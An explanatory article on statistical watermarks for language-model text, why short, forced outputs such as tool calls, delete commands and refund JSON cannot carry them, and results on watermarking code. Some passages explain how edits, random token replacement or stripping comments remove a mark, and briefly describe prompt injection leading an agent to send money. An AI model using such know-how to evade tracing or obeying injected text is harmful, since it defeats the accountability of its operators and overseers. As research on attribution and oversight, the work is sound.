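# AI outputs that cannot carry a statistical watermark, and other ways to trace them

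## How a text watermark works and what an AI agent outputs

A statistical text watermark is a hidden pattern in a language model's word choices. The company that serves the model uses a secret key to create the pattern as the model writes, and a detector with the key can later test a passage for it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces the technique from a scheme he devised at OpenAI in 2022, through Google's Gemini chatbots, to Anthropic's Claude models.

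A statistical watermark can only be embedded where the model has some choice about what to write. An essay offers hundreds of small choices, but a payment instruction or a command that deletes a folder offers hardly any. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling other software, use such short outputs to move money and change computer systems. Anyone who wants to trace these actions afterwards may therefore need signed logs, attestation (signed evidence of which software, model or credential was behind the action), or monitoring software that checks the agent while it works.

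### Tokens and entropy

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a word fragment or a symbol, and typical vocabularies hold 50,000 or more of them (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023). At each step, the model processes the user's prompt and the text so far, then computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Software outside the neural network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Both families of watermark described below intervene around that draw, so neither requires retraining the model.

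The number of words the model could reasonably draw varies widely from one position to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and the choice would matter little to a reader. After "2 + 2 =", the only reasonable continuation is "4".

Entropy measures this difference in bits. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability. Two equally likely words give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single possible token gives 0. At most forced positions, other tokens still have a small probability. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that after "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. If the probability were exactly 99% and one other word had the remaining 1%, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits.

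Entropy here is a property of the model's probabilities in a given context, so a sentence that is nearly certain for one model may be one of many likely options for another. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) write that entropy depends on the prompt, the model, and sampling settings such as the "temperature". At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. They also note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. If that tendency holds, better models leave less room for a watermark on the same task.

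A low-entropy output is one that the task largely dictates, so another writer would probably produce the same string. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that sums an array, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, where the opening characters almost determine the rest. They identify two difficulties with watermarking such text. First, a person and a machine would write the same line, so it holds no evidence of its origin. Second, swapping in a different token to add that evidence risks making the output worse.

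### Green lists and keyed randomness

Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermark text by raising the probability of certain tokens. Before each token is drawn, their software computes a hash of the preceding token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". A hash turns any input into a random-looking number that is always the same for that input. A provider can keep the split secret by mixing a key into the hash. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token and draws as usual. The lists change with the preceding token, so "overcast" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

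Adding δ has more effect when the model has a free choice of token than when one token is nearly forced. With δ = 2, a value from the paper's experiments, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. Suppose the model gave "overcast" and "grey" 50% each, and "overcast" is green and "grey" is red. "Overcast" then comes out 88% of the time. Now suppose the model gave 99% to the 4 after "2 + 2 =" and 1% to a wrong answer, and the 4 is red and the wrong answer is green. The 4 still comes out 93% of the time, so this adds little to the watermark, but the chance of a wrong sum rises from 1% to 7%. An earlier, cruder version in the same paper barred red tokens altogether, which would forbid "Obama" after "Barack" whenever the hash put "Obama" on the red list.

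The other family keeps the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers used to draw each token. Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), proposed drawing tokens with a cryptographic function whose key only OpenAI would hold. The function's output looks random to anyone without the key. Under the exact rule, given in the AXRP interview, the function uses each candidate token and the few tokens before it to compute a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

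In the earlier example, "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%. If r is 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", squaring gives 0.36 and 0.64, so "grey" wins. For the 4 at 99%, even an r of 0.3 is nearly always enough, because the rival at 1% has its r raised to the hundredth power and would need an r above roughly 0.988 to win. Averaged over all possible values of r, each token appears with exactly its original probability, which is why Aaronson could promise a watermark with no loss of quality. This holds at forced positions too, so the 4 appears as often as it would without the watermark, but it carries almost no trace of the key.

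Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the scheme that Dathathri and colleagues describe, achieves a similar result with a knockout tournament. In their simplest example, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. After three rounds, each with its own scoring function, the winner becomes the next token. (Their experiments generally use 30 rounds.) If the candidates include both "overcast" and "grey", the key can affect which one wins. But when the model gives "4" a probability of 99%, all eight candidates are "4" about 92% of the time, and then "4" wins whatever the key is.

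The families overlap somewhat. The tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average with two candidates per match, but with more than two it distorts them, which strengthens the mark and sacrifices some quality, much as a green list does.

### What the detector computes

A detector needs the text and the key. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, which is useful because people rarely publish their prompts. For a green-list watermark, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, for which each list made a quarter of the vocabulary green. A writer unaware of the lists would use about 9 green tokens. The passage has 28, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion. For keyed randomness, the detector recomputes the numbers attached to the tokens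 and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain.

Either way, the evidence builds up over many tokens, and one token provides almost none. In the strictest green-list version, where half the vocabulary is green and every token in the text is green, a text needs 16 tokens to cross the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. Realistic watermarks need more tokens. Aaronson reported in 2022 that a few hundred seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal with the OpenAI prototype.

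A false positive occurs when the detector flags a text that someone wrote without the key. The false-positive rate depends on the threshold that the detector's owner sets. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the rate at 3 in 100,000 for a threshold four standard deviations above the expected count. At that rate, a company that screened a million ordinary emails would wrongly flag about 30 of them. With a higher threshold, the detector produces fewer false positives but misses more marked texts.

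The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent test, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name twenty times will contain twenty green tokens because of one coincidence. The paper's remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once. Structured data tends to repeat the same field names, so this rule would presumably leave far fewer tokens to count.

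### From model text to executed action

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent pursues a goal over many steps, whereas older AI systems handled isolated tasks. When something goes wrong, there may therefore be no single faulty answer to examine. The incident unfolds over a trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's actions and the responses it received.

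The agent's model still produces only tokens. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. A tool call gets from text to action in a loop:

1. The application sends the model a request, together with a list of available tools and a schema for each, which fixes the names and types of its arguments.
2. The model replies with a tool call. In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and an object holding the arguments.
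3. The application extracts the arguments and runs the operation, for example a database query or a file write.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, which either makes another call or finishes.

The model provider runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. For most tools, the code belongs to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its software and records. Ezell and colleagues call the code between the model and its tools "scaffolding". Scaffolding can contain bugs, and an operator can change it, so evidence of what the model wrote is not automatically evidence of what the tool did, or vice versa. The model's exact text may also be lost. For example, a payment system typically stores an amount and an order number but discards the model's spacing and punctuation.

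Developers also have good reasons to remove what little choice a tool call leaves the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the order number is known from an earlier menu, the refund function should not take it as an argument, and ordinary code should supply it. The guide also recommends a strict mode that holds calls to the schema, and it describes a setting that forces the model to call one particular function. These practices make agents more reliable, but they also reduce the entropy that a watermark needs.

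### A session with a support agent

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with access to its mail, its payment system and the server that holds the code of its website. A customer complains that the checkout charged her 40 euros for express delivery she never ordered. The agent traces the charge to a bug. In the course of the session it writes:

- (a) an email of 300 words to the customer, with an apology and an explanation;
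- (b) a patch of 40 lines of Python that repairs the checkout;
- (c) a tool call in JSON, a common format for structured data, that refunds 40 euros on her order;
- (d) the shell command `rm -rf build/`, which deletes the folder of old build files and everything in it, without asking for confirmation;
- (e) the single word "approve", in answer to a release system that asks whether the patch may go live.

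The refund call might look like this:

```
{"name": "refund_order",
 "input": {"order_id": "10472", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}}
```

The shop's developers chose the function name and the field names, the order number comes from the complaint, and the overcharge determines the amount. A human clerk filling in the same form would send the same data. The email could have been worded in countless ways, and at 300 words it is probably about 400 tokens long. The approval may be a real decision if the model was unsure whether to choose "approve" or "reject", but a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information.

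People disagree about how much of a watermark a code patch can carry. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because it often has to be exact, though comments still leave room for free choices. Aaronson, answering a reader of his blog, thought most code should have plenty of entropy, given the freedom in variable names, whitespace and the order of operations (c=a+b or c=b+a). Experiments can settle how much of that freedom a detector can use.

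In this session, an output's length has little to do with its consequences. The email commits the shop to almost nothing, while 13 characters can wipe a folder. Ezell and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the computer unusable.

### What an investigator may ask

If the shop's accountant later disputes the refund, or the deleted folder turns out to have held the only copy of something, an investigator will have several questions to answer. Evidence that answers one of them may be useless for the others.

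The command may not have come from an AI, since an employee with the right password could have typed the same thing. If it did come from an AI, the product's name may not identify the model, because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, an agent can comprise several models or even other AI systems. The agent could have been run by the shop, a contractor, or an intruder with a copy of the shop's credentials. It may also have acted without the shop's authority. The customer's message might have contained a prompt injection, which is text crafted to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions, and in that case the shop's agent sent the money although nobody at the shop had asked for it. Finally, someone may have altered the record since, as the operator usually keeps the logs and may also be the party with the most to lose from them.

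Researchers mostly propose using records to investigate agent incidents. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that logs let an investigator link an agent's behaviour to specific user choices, and that the company deploying the agent and the provider of a tool could each keep their own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues want security incident reports to track delegation and trust boundaries so that investigators can find where a breach began, and they note that legal proceedings may require verifiable forensic evidence.

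A watermark can help show whether an AI was involved and, to some extent, which model. Each provider has its own key, so a positive result points to that provider's models. Aaronson has suggested that a mark could also encode the particular model and perhaps a few more bits of information. The result is still a probability, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic says its own watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that nothing in it identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. As long as the key stays secret, the investigator must also trust its owner to run the test honestly. The host of AXRP raised this worry with Aaronson, using the example of a police inquiry in which a positive result would embarrass the company. Even an honest positive result on the shop's email would not show who told the agent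 to pay.

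## What theory says about marking predictable text

A green-list detector needs more tokens when the text is more predictable, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues derived a formula for how many. Later work found limits that apply to every possible watermarking scheme, and cryptographers have looked for the weakest conditions under which a watermark can still work.

### The green-list test

Suppose a text has T tokens, of which G are green, and each green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without the key will use about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

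z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The detector flags the text if z is above 4. If half the vocabulary is green and the text has 200 tokens, about 100 would be green by chance, and the threshold is about 128 green tokens.

To predict G for watermarked text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define "spike entropy", a measure that is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. Recall that their scheme adds a bias δ to the logits of green tokens. At a position where the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the spike entropy is

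S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), where m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

With γ = 1/2 and δ = 2, m is about 0.76. Unlike entropy in bits, S doesn't fall to zero at a forced position. A single possible token gives 1/1.76, or 0.568, while an even spread over thousands of tokens gives nearly 1. If S is the average over the whole text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

[γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))] × S × T

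which comes to 0.881 × S × T for these settings.

For a text of forced tokens, 0.881 × 0.568 is 0.5, so half the tokens are green, as in human writing. The key randomly makes the only possible token green or not, and the bias has no other token to promote. Forced tokens therefore add noise but no signal. Suppose 90 fairly free tokens give a z of 4. Adding 270 forced tokens leaves the surplus of green tokens the same but doubles the standard deviation, so z drops to 2.

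Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the formula on about 500 continuations of news-like text, each 200 tokens long, generated by a small language model, OPT-1.3B. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the formula predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, and all the misses were in the most predictable quarter, the one with the lowest spike entropy. In the missed texts, the model had typically reproduced human writing that it had memorised.

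The bound also gives the length of text a detector needs. At a spike entropy of 0.807, the expected z reaches 4 after about 90 tokens. At 0.60, the surplus of green tokens falls from 21 per hundred to fewer than 3, and the bound on the expected z reaches 4 only after about 4,900 tokens. The required length is so much greater because it grows with the inverse square of the surplus, which is about seven times smaller.

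A spike entropy of 0.60 is not unusual. A position has about that value if the model gives 95% to one token and 5% to another. The bound is pessimistic for a text consisting only of such positions. A direct calculation gives about 57 green tokens per hundred, so the expected z reaches 4 after roughly 860 tokens. That is still far more than the few dozen tokens in the support agent's refund call. When the expected z is exactly 4, about half of the texts fall short of the threshold.

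### A limit for every scheme

A better-designed watermark might need fewer tokens, but every scheme faces a limit that can be proved in a few lines.

Let D(x) be the probability that the model writes output x, and suppose the watermark leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Each possible key flags some set of outputs. The provider draws the key at random, and for any fixed text, the probability that the key flags it is at most α, the false-positive rate. The detector catches x only if the model writes x and the key also flags x. The first event has probability D(x) and the second has probability at most α. The probability that both happen can't exceed the smaller of the two, so adding up over all outputs gives

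probability of detection ≤ Σ min(D(x), α)

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, proved this limit in an equivalent form, as the lowest possible rate of missed detections, and showed that a detector with access to the model and the prompt can reach it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, found that the limit stays the same even if a designer can choose the distribution of the random numbers that the generator and detector share, although a good choice makes the detector simpler.

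Suppose the support agent could delete the build folder with any of eight equally likely commands, such as `rm -rf build/`, `rm -r build` or `rm -rf ./build`. Each has a probability of 1/8. If α is one in a million, each contributes at most one in a million to the sum, so the detector catches the agent with a probability of at most 0.000008. For other numbers of equally likely outputs, the limits are:

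| Equally likely outputs | Bits of choice | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0008% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 32,768 | 15 | 3.3% |
| 524,288 | 19 | 52% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 100% |

Reliable detection at this false-positive rate therefore takes about 20 bits of choice. In the first row, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, so the detector flags the agent's command as often as it would flag the same command typed by an employee. Raising α to 1% doesn't help much. The detector could then catch up to 8% of the agent's commands in the eight-command case, but it would also flag one in every hundred commands that people typed.

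A detector that has only the key needs slightly more than 20 bits. It can't tailor the flagged set to the outputs the model was likely to write, so it has to flag a random millionth of all strings. With 2^20 candidate outputs, there is a 35% chance that none of them is in the flagged set, in which case the output can't be watermarked. Three more bits reduce that chance to about 0.02%, according to a formula from Huang and colleagues.

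The 20 bits must also be in the particular output the model wrote. Suppose an agent answers "approve" 99% of the time and otherwise writes a long report with 2,000 bits of entropy. Its average entropy is about 20 bits, yet no detector can catch more than about 1% of its answers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, use a construction of this kind to show that average entropy is the wrong measure. They instead use "empirical entropy", log2(1/D(x)), where D(x) is the probability that the model produces the output x. By this measure, the report has about 2,000 bits and "approve" has 0.01.

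### Changing the output to carry the mark

The limit assumes that the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but a green list changes them. If the watermark changes the distribution from D to P, the same argument applies to P, and the limit becomes Σ min(P(x), α). This limit is higher when P spreads its probability over more outputs.

The total variation distance, ε, is the share of probability that the watermark moves from some outputs to others. Huang and colleagues show that the watermark can raise the detection rate by at most ε. For a forced output, the detection rate is at most α + ε, where α is the false-positive rate. So to catch a forced output half the time, the watermark must replace it with something else about half the time.

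The replacements must also be outputs that the model would choose less than once in a million times, because only those can raise the sum. In the folder example, all eight commands have probabilities far above α, so moving probability among them gains nothing. Each such output adds at most one in a million, so a detection rate of 50% would require about 500,000 different commands. If the software accepts only the original eight, the limit stays at 0.000008 however much the watermark distorts the model's choices. The formula of He and colleagues includes this cap.

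Distortion in an email may be harmless, because the customer won't mind if the watermark swaps "grey" for "overcast". In the refund call, an output the model would not have chosen probably means refunding a different amount or a different order. A provider could instead vary the spacing or field sequence in the JSON without affecting the payment. That would give the watermark some real choices, but the evidence would last only as long as somebody kept the exact string.

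### How length grows as entropy falls

The limit is expressed in bits, but an investigator measures text in tokens. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two for a watermark based on keyed randomness. The detector scores each token and adds up the scores. In unmarked text, the total for T tokens has a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T. In marked text, the mean is higher by at least 0.645 times the text's total entropy in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

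At one bit of entropy per token, this bound puts the mean four standard deviations above chance after about 80 tokens. At a tenth of a bit, reaching that level takes about 8,000 tokens. The signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the noise only with its square root, so text with a tenth of the entropy must be a hundred times as long to reach the same level.

The distribution of entropy across the text also matters. Suppose every tenth token has a full bit of entropy and the others are forced. A detector that could ignore the forced tokens would need only 80 free ones, which a text of 800 tokens would contain. *TextSeal* accordingly gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy.

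Huang and colleagues proved that this inverse-square growth is avoidable. If the tokens are independent and have an average entropy of h, the best possible scheme needs a text length proportional to ln(1/h)/h, while the earlier schemes needed one proportional to 1/h². When h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the required length grows by a factor of about 20 instead of 100.

No scheme can avoid all of this growth without changing the model's probabilities. If the model gives the expected token a 99% probability at every position, there is still a 1% chance that it picks that token 459 times in a row. The result is the single most predictable string, which a watermark can almost never mark. A scheme with a miss rate below 1% therefore needs more than 459 tokens, although a text of that length already contains about 37 bits of entropy.

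Huang and colleagues' scheme isn't a simple practical procedure, but Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gets close to its efficiency by changing only the detector for Aaronson's watermark. That watermark chooses a low-probability token only if the token's keyed random number r is very close to 1. The original detector gives the chosen token a score of ln(1/(1 − r)), while Lattimore's score grows like 1/√(1 − r), up to a cap. The two scores are 4.6 and 10 at r = 0.99, and 9.2 and 100 at r = 0.9999, so rare departures from the expected token count for much more in the new detector. When the less likely of two tokens has probability β, the new detector needs a text of roughly 1/β tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lattimore proves that this is nearly the best any detector can do without access to the model, assuming that the tokens are independent. Both detectors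 fail if every token is forced.

Huang and colleagues also compared schemes at different temperatures on the model Llama 2 7B Chat, with a false-positive rate of 2%. Aaronson's scheme needed 93 tokens to detect the watermark at temperature 1, 190 at 0.7 and 890 at 0.3. It can't work at temperature zero, because the model's output is deterministic. Their own scheme needed 15, 24 and about 60 tokens at the same three temperatures, but its detector had access to the model, and they did not test it against edits. The green-list scheme needed 136 tokens at temperature 1 and only 65 at temperature zero, where it still works because it changes what the model writes.

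### Watermarks that nobody can notice without the key

Some schemes preserve the model's probabilities for a single answer but not for several answers together. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an extreme example. A model is supposed to write a random string of zeros and ones, but the watermark makes it write the secret key, which is also random. The first answer has exactly the right distribution, but every later answer is a copy of it.

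Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send both as many prompts as it has time for. A noticeable loss of quality would let an algorithm tell them apart, so an undetectable watermark can't cause one.

One simple scheme generates complete answers until it finds one for which a keyed function returns b zeros. The detector applies the same function to the text. An unrelated text passes with probability 2^−b, so b = 20 gives a false-positive rate of about one in a million, but the provider then has to generate about a million answers for each marked answer it sends. If the model has only eight possible answers, probably none of them passes, however often the provider tries. The scheme therefore marks only answers with enough empirical entropy and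 sends the others unmarked.

The main construction works token by token, and for simplicity it treats each token as a single bit:

1. The software first draws tokens with ordinary randomness and keeps track of their empirical entropy.
2. Once this passes a set amount, the tokens written so far serve as a seed, which is almost certain never to occur again in another answer.
3. The key and the seed together determine a number between 0 and 1 for each later position. The model writes a 1 if that number is no greater than the probability of a 1, and otherwise a 0.
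4. The detector tries every possible starting segment of the text as the seed and checks whether the rest matches the numbers unusually well.

The scheme relies only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on them too. For an output of L bits, the scheme needs a total empirical entropy of the order of λ√L, where the security parameter λ sets how hard the scheme is to break. An output four times as long needs only twice as much entropy in total, and half as much per token.

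Christ and colleagues also prove that an undetectable scheme must leave low-entropy outputs unmarked. At most 2^t outputs can have an empirical entropy of t bits or less. Someone without the key can send the same prompt to the watermarked and unwatermarked models many times and compare how often each of these outputs appears. This would soon reveal any sizeable bias when t is three bits, because there are at most eight outputs to count, but it is infeasible when t is 100 bits, so a watermark can go undetected at that level.

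The min(D, α) limit concerns whether the detector can catch the output at all, while this result concerns whether outsiders can notice the watermark. A provider that didn't mind outsiders noticing could ignore this result but would still face the min(D, α) limit.

### Codes that survive editing

The detector of Christ and colleagues needs a long enough unbroken stretch of the original text, and it may not find one if someone has replaced a word every few lines. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, address this by building the watermark on an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even after some symbols have changed. This redundancy is normally easy to see, but the codewords of a pseudorandom code look like random bits to anyone without the key.

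The provider replaces the randomness that normally selects tokens with the bits of a codeword. If a model chooses between two tokens at each step and both have a probability of 50%, the choice copies the codeword's bit. If the split is 60 to 40, the choice disagrees with the bit 10% of the time. At 90 to 10, it disagrees 40% of the time. When one token is certain, the choice disagrees half the time, so it has no relation to the codeword. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword that gets noisier as entropy falls.

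The detector uses a secret list of small groups of positions. In a codeword, the number of ones in each group tends to be even, while in unrelated text this is true of only half the groups. If each group has five positions and there is 10% noise, 66% of the groups have an even number of ones, and the detector needs about 150 groups to detect the difference at four standard deviations. With 40% noise, only 50.016% do, and it needs about 156 million groups. In the actual construction, the groups grow slowly with the length of the codeword, which also contains some deliberate noise. The same code can be practical for text with 60–40 choices but far out of reach for text with 90–10 choices.

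Christ and Gunn base the secrecy of their codes on a problem called learning parity with noise. An attacker sees many sums of secret bits, some of them wrong, and has to tell them from random bits. Cryptographers widely believe this is hard. The proof requires either that it stay hard for attackers with far more computing time than the usual assumption allows, or a second, less standard assumption. The watermark survives random changes to any fixed share of the tokens below half. It also survives random deletions if the text has enough variety and seldom repeats words.

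Real edits aren't random, especially when an attacker makes them. Golowich and Moitra designed a scheme that survives a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even when an adversary chooses them. Each token stands for a position in a hidden binary codeword, so deleting a token removes one position from a list without shifting everything after it. An ordinary code can handle that loss. The scheme assumes that "local weak pseudorandom functions" exist, which is a weaker kind of assumption than Christ and Gunn's.

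However, the scheme needs a large vocabulary, and each token must have, on average, a constant fraction of the maximum entropy that the vocabulary allows. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 15.6 bits, so even a quarter of it would be almost 4 bits per token. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) puts the entropy of typical language models at around one bit per word. Golowich and Moitra say that some such requirement is unavoidable, because if only a vanishing share of the tokens have any entropy, an adversary can overwrite just those.

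### One bit per token

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, lowered the requirement to about one bit of empirical entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, for example one in ten, over a sufficiently long stretch. The vocabulary can be of any size. Their method turns each token into one bit:

1. A secret function assigns 0 or 1 at random to every token in the vocabulary.
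2. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. If one candidate has a 0 and the other a 1, the software writes the one that matches the next bit of a pseudorandom codeword.
4. If both have the same bit, it picks one of them at random.

Without the key, the codeword looks random, so this amounts to drawing a token in the usual way. A token with at least one bit of empirical entropy had a probability of at most 1/2. The two candidates therefore differ at least half the time, and the function gives them different bits in half of those cases. The software can thus choose the right bit at least a quarter of the time, and otherwise gets it by luck half the time. The token's bit therefore matches the codeword with probability 5/8, against 1/2 for unmarked text. If one token in ten is like this and the rest are forced, the text matches the codeword at 51.25%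 of positions. Given enough tokens, a suitable code can recover the codeword from those matches.

Mazor and colleagues prove that the scheme works for sufficiently long texts, but their theorem gives no number of tokens to compare with a 40-line patch. Their assumptions depend on which edits the watermark must survive. For random substitutions, they need the same strong version of learning parity with noise as Christ and Gunn. To handle random deletions as well, they assume a "natural" prompt, one for which the mismatches between text and codeword look like independent coin flips. They doubt this assumption because real text has common phrases and low-entropy stretches, and nearby tokens are related. For edits chosen by an adversary, they use a newer code, from *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), whose security depends on a non-standard assumption. The watermark then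 tolerates only a very small share of edits, which scales with roughly the fourth power of the share of free tokens, so halving the share of free tokens cuts the tolerated share of edits to about a sixteenth.

When each token has one bit of entropy, any scheme can also survive only a limited amount of editing. Mazor and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Zero" or "One" at each position with equal probability. By changing up to half of the tokens, an adversary can turn the output into any of at least half the possible sequences (11 of 16 for four tokens and two changes). If the detector misses even one of these, the adversary can switch to it and escape detection. If the detector flags all of them, its false-positive rate on a random sequence is at least 50%.

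The adversary doesn't need to know which sequences are safe. Replacing every token with the result of a fresh coin flip changes about half of them on average and produces a sequence that has no connection with the key. This applies to outputs with two valid options at each step, such as a series of yes-or-no fields, although the flips would also change the output's meaning. It does not carry over directly to richer text, where a random replacement would usually produce nonsense.

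### Forced, short and long outputs

The proofs support three narrow claims about watermarking low-entropy text, and each applies to a different part of the support agent's session. The general claim that such text can't carry a watermark is too broad.

An output with only one possible value cannot carry a watermark. If the complaint and the schema fully determine the refund call, better detectors and stronger cryptography cannot raise the detection rate above the false-positive rate unless the watermark changes the call.

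A short output with only a little choice cannot carry a reliable mark. A watermark could influence the agent's approval or its choice of delete command, but the evidence would be far too weak to support an accusation. Reliability depends on the total bits of entropy, so a short output with enough of them can carry a reliable mark. A random 20-letter password has 94 bits, although a provider would have good reasons not to let a watermark key influence passwords.

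A long output can carry a mark even if most of its tokens are predictable. The 40-line patch may be long enough, but the proofs require its free choices to stay together, in order and mostly unedited. If a program strips the comments and renames the variables, most of the evidence may disappear while the patch still works. Splitting the output causes a similar problem, as when an agent writes 800 tokens across 40 separate tool calls. At a tenth of a bit per token, the whole sequence has 80 bits, but each call has only two. A detector that tests each call separately will find almost nothing, so someone has to keep the full sequence to combine the evidence, as in schemes that try to pool it over many actions.

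These figures are for detecting that a particular provider's model wrote the text. Identifying which customer used the model requires more bits. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) treats detection and attribution as separate problems with separate thresholds. If a provider gives each of a million customers a different key and tests a text against all of them, each test needs a false-positive rate of one in a trillion to keep the overall rate at one in a million. The min(D, α) limit then requires about 40 bits instead of 20.

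## Experiments with text watermarks on code and tool calls

In theory, a 40-line patch can be long enough to carry a watermark even if most of its tokens are forced. Researchers have tested this mainly on short Python programs. For tool calls, they have instead studied whether a watermark changes what an agent does.

### How researchers test a code watermark

A typical experiment uses a benchmark of programming problems with automatic tests, such as HumanEval, which has 164 problems, or MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks. A language model tries to solve each problem with the watermark on. The researchers then measure the share of programs that pass their tests at the first attempt and the share that the detector flags. They need both figures because a watermark that ruined the programs could still be easy to detect.

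They also have to set the false-positive rate, usually at 1% or 5%. Many papers also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four watermarks on StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, at a false-positive rate below 5%.

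| Watermark | HumanEval: programs that pass | HumanEval: detected | MBPP: programs that pass | MBPP: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Green list on every token | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| EWD | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

With the ordinary green-list watermark, the model produced about a quarter fewer working programs on HumanEval and over a third fewer on MBPP. SWEET, EWD and Invisible Entropy are attempts to reduce that loss or to get more evidence of the watermark from the same program.

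### Repairs for predictable code

After `import numpy as`, a code model almost always writes `np`. Gu and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.048 at this point. SWEET, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the green list only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. Its detector skips tokens below that threshold, such as this `np`.

More programs passed on both benchmarks with SWEET than with the ordinary green list. Detection improved on HumanEval but dropped from 72% to 54% on MBPP. The drop may be because short programs have few high-entropy tokens, so a detector that skips the rest has too few to count.

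EWD, from Lu and colleagues (2024), marks every token and changes the detector instead, giving more weight to tokens where the model had more choice. *TextSeal* later applied this idea to keyed randomness. Because EWD changes only detection, it can't repair a program that the green list has broken. More of EWD's programs passed in the table because Gu and colleagues ran each method with its own published settings.

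Another approach chooses which tokens to watermark by their role in the program. According to *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025), STONE, by Kim and colleagues, marks only tokens that are not part of the syntax. A wrong bracket usually breaks a program, while a different variable name usually doesn't. But a token's role is only a rough guide to its entropy. In the support agent's refund call, the field name `amount` isn't punctuation or a keyword, but the schema allows no alternative.

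The SWEET and EWD detectors have to run the original model on the text to find out which tokens had high entropy. This is slow, and a provider that wanted outsiders to run the test would have to give them the model. When Gu and colleagues substituted a model with about 1 billion parameters, SWEET's detection rate on HumanEval dropped from 79% to 62%, slightly below that of the ordinary green list.

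Invisible Entropy replaces the original model with a small classifier that predicts whether the next token has high or low entropy, and it chooses a separate threshold for each text. With 130 million parameters in total, it detected about as many programs as SWEET did with the full model, so it reduces computation but does not improve detection.

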